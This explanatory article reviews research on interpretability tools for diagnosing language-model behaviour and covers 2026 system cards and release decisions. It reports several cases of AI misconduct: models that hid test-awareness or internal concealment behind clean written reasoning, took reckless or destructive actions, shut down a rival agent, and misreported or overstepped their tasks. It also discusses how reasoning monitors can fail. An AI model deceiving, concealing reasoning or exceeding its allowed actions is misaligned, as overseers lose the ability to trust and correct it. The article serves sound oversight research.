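The randomNum example came from this process. The mistake almost disappeared when the agent renamed the inputs "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". To check whether any new names would help, the agent tried others. The mistake still occurred with "upper" and "lower" but mostly went away with "multiplier" and "offset", which supports the explanation that names suggesting a range mislead the model.

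In another investigation, a model made up a file name when it used a software tool because of an instruction to respond with "NO other text". Without this instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing. A developer might add such an instruction just to keep the output tidy, and ordinary tests without it would not reveal the problem.

An investigation cost about $1.90 in fees for the Claude models, plus the cost of running the model under study, so a developer could afford to run thousands before a release. But CHIVE covers only behaviours that occur in at least 30% of responses. It leaves out rarer failures, which could still affect many people in a widely used product.

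### Testing whether white-box tools reveal causes

Karvonen and colleagues used the edits to create a test for explanation tools. Each item is a claim that one of the edits would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if the change was at most 15 points. They left out edits with effects in between.

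This gap keeps random variation from producing many wrong labels. With 30 responses before an edit and 30 after it, the standard error of the difference can be as high as 13 points, so a change of 15 points could easily be due to chance. A change of 50 points is almost four times that standard error. The renaming changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about it was true. The false claims were also plausible, because each came from an idea the agent had thought worth testing.

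For Gemma-3-27B, this process and further filtering left 1,294 claims, about half of them true. Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It did this once with only the conversation, and again with up to five uses of a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder.

None of the three tools improved the predictor's performance. Across all the settings tried on Gemma, AUC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. The overall result was the same with a second model under study, Qwen3-8B, and with predictors from OpenAI and Google. Another Claude model spent a night tuning the instructions and settings for each tool, but this did not help either.

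The predictor did use the tools' output. Sometimes a tool revealed a useful fact, such as an association the model had memorised. At other times the tool missed the relevant information or pointed the predictor to the wrong cause, which cancelled out the gains.

The filters removed some behaviours that a developer might care about. Karvonen and colleagues excluded claims without a clear cause, such as that a story's heroine changes from Sarah to Anna after minor rewording. This makes sense in a test of explanations, since such changes may have no simple explanation. But a model whose medical advice changes after minor rewording has a robustness problem.

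### Why planted and natural behaviours can give different results

Training a model on a narrow set of examples tends to leave content in its internal activity that is unrelated to the current prompt. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model trained to keep a word secret. An auditor can look for a concept that is active just before the model responds but appears nowhere in the conversation. That concept is likely to be the secret word.

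For natural behaviours, the cause is usually in the prompt. The randomNum conversation contained both the names "max" and "min" and the mistaken range, so a developer learns nothing new from a tool that only mentions them. She needs to know that the names caused the mistake, and the tools' outputs almost never identified such causal links.

The two studies also used different tasks. AuditBench's agent had to discover an unknown behaviour, so a hint about the right topic could save it a lot of searching, whereas CHIVE's predictor already knew the behaviour and the proposed cause. The predictor was also a stronger model than AuditBench's agent and may have had less to gain from a tool. In AuditBench, white-box tools helped on only some of the models, so the two studies' results are closer than they first appear.

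Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read the model's internal activity but not change it or the prompt. Each label came from editing a prompt and recording what happened, so a predictor that could edit the prompt could have repeated the experiment, and one that could steer the internal activity could have come close. This read-only access made it possible to test what reading the activity adds, but it excluded steering and other tools that work by intervening. It also leaves the best achievable score unknown, because nobody knows how many outcomes can be predicted without running the edit.

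A developer with access to the model should test the edit directly. The tools' failure matters more for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether the model took a situation to be a test without saying so. If the tools can't identify causes in cases researchers can check, we have less reason to trust them in cases nobody can check. A tool could still correctly show that the model recognised a test without showing that this changed its behaviour.

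Even for detecting bad behaviour, reading the conversation can work better than reading the model's internal activity. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* compared methods on tasks that included spotting cheating, lies and undue agreement with the user. Activation oracles, which read the internal activity, had an average AUC of 0.796, while a more capable outside model that read only the conversation had 0.828. A version of the model trained to answer questions about its own behaviour reached 0.907, but it only roughly matched an outside model when every method had to reason before stating a probability.

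Researchers disagree about whether such a model has information that outsiders lack. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports that two other models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers take this as evidence that a model's access to its own internal activity helps. But both models scored below the outside model that had received no such training, so the difference may partly reflect the choice of models. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with two models of about the same size and found no sign of an advantage, since each learned to predict the other's behaviour as accurately as its own.

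### What system cards reported in 2026

When large AI laboratories release a major model, they publish a system card, which is a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic has used white-box tools in several of these assessments, including natural-language autoencoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the tool helped diagnose several safety-related behaviours and revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested without mentioning it in its output. They checked these findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt.

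In one case, a model responded in Russian to an English prompt because it had been trained on faulty data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. In another, a calculator returned a wrong answer to a sum, and the model ignored it and gave the right answer, which it had already computed while reading the question. The model did not tell the user about the conflict.

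Karvonen and colleagues tested whether anyone needed a tool to think of such causes. They described four of the published cases to two older Claude models, trained before the paper came out, and asked for five possible causes of each. For every case, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. This suggests that the tool was more useful for choosing between explanations than for thinking of them. But the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess.

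Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, followed in April 2026. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of part of its system card, when the model misbehaved, white-box tools regularly showed internal activity related to rule-breaking, concealment and manipulation, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of a problem. Occasionally, its unwritten reasoning also concerned how a grader would score its work. The assessment found no consistent harmful goals but did not rule out all risk. Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before its own staff could use the model in tools that act on their behalf.

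In June, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. White-box analyses indicated that the model represented these actions as wrong while taking them. Better instructions might correct a misunderstanding, but they would do less to fix a model that already represents an action as forbidden. Anthropic released both models after an automated behavioural assessment found a low level of misconduct, similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8.

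In all three assessments, the white-box tools gave Anthropic information that the models' responses had not. But in many of these cases, nobody can check the finding against a known answer. Karvonen and colleagues note that system cards usually present such findings cautiously for this reason. The public accounts also don't show how often the tools raised false alarms, or whether a white-box finding alone has ever changed a decision to release a model.

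### Behaviour tests that stopped a release

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a month before its planned release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to do. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name.

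This was an A/B comparison of two models' behaviour, and none of the reports mentions an explanation tool. The new model was better in some respects. For example, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* mentions that it gave up less often on hard tasks. Such gains might have hidden the decline in honesty if all the test results had been averaged.

OpenAI had already required an alignment evaluation before internal use of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and it monitored all of that model's activity, including its written reasoning. Monitoring written reasoning does not require a white-box tool, because the reasoning is part of the text a model produces. Such monitoring is useful only as long as the model writes down the considerations that affect its decisions.

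### An outside review and a change of priorities

In an August 2026 report on the risks from its models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". According to the Japanese technology site ITmedia, the change followed results from deliberately extreme tests of model behaviour. In one test, Mythos 5 shut down a competing AI agent.

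METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then reviewed the report. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk is low.

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team, which develops the company's white-box tools, aimed for a full account of how neural networks work. On December 3, 2026, the team announced that it was now concentrating on safety research that could be useful immediately or within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

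One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another is the need to find the causes of real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on people and computers. Anthropic already uses tools that translate internal activity into text to monitor models in use, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
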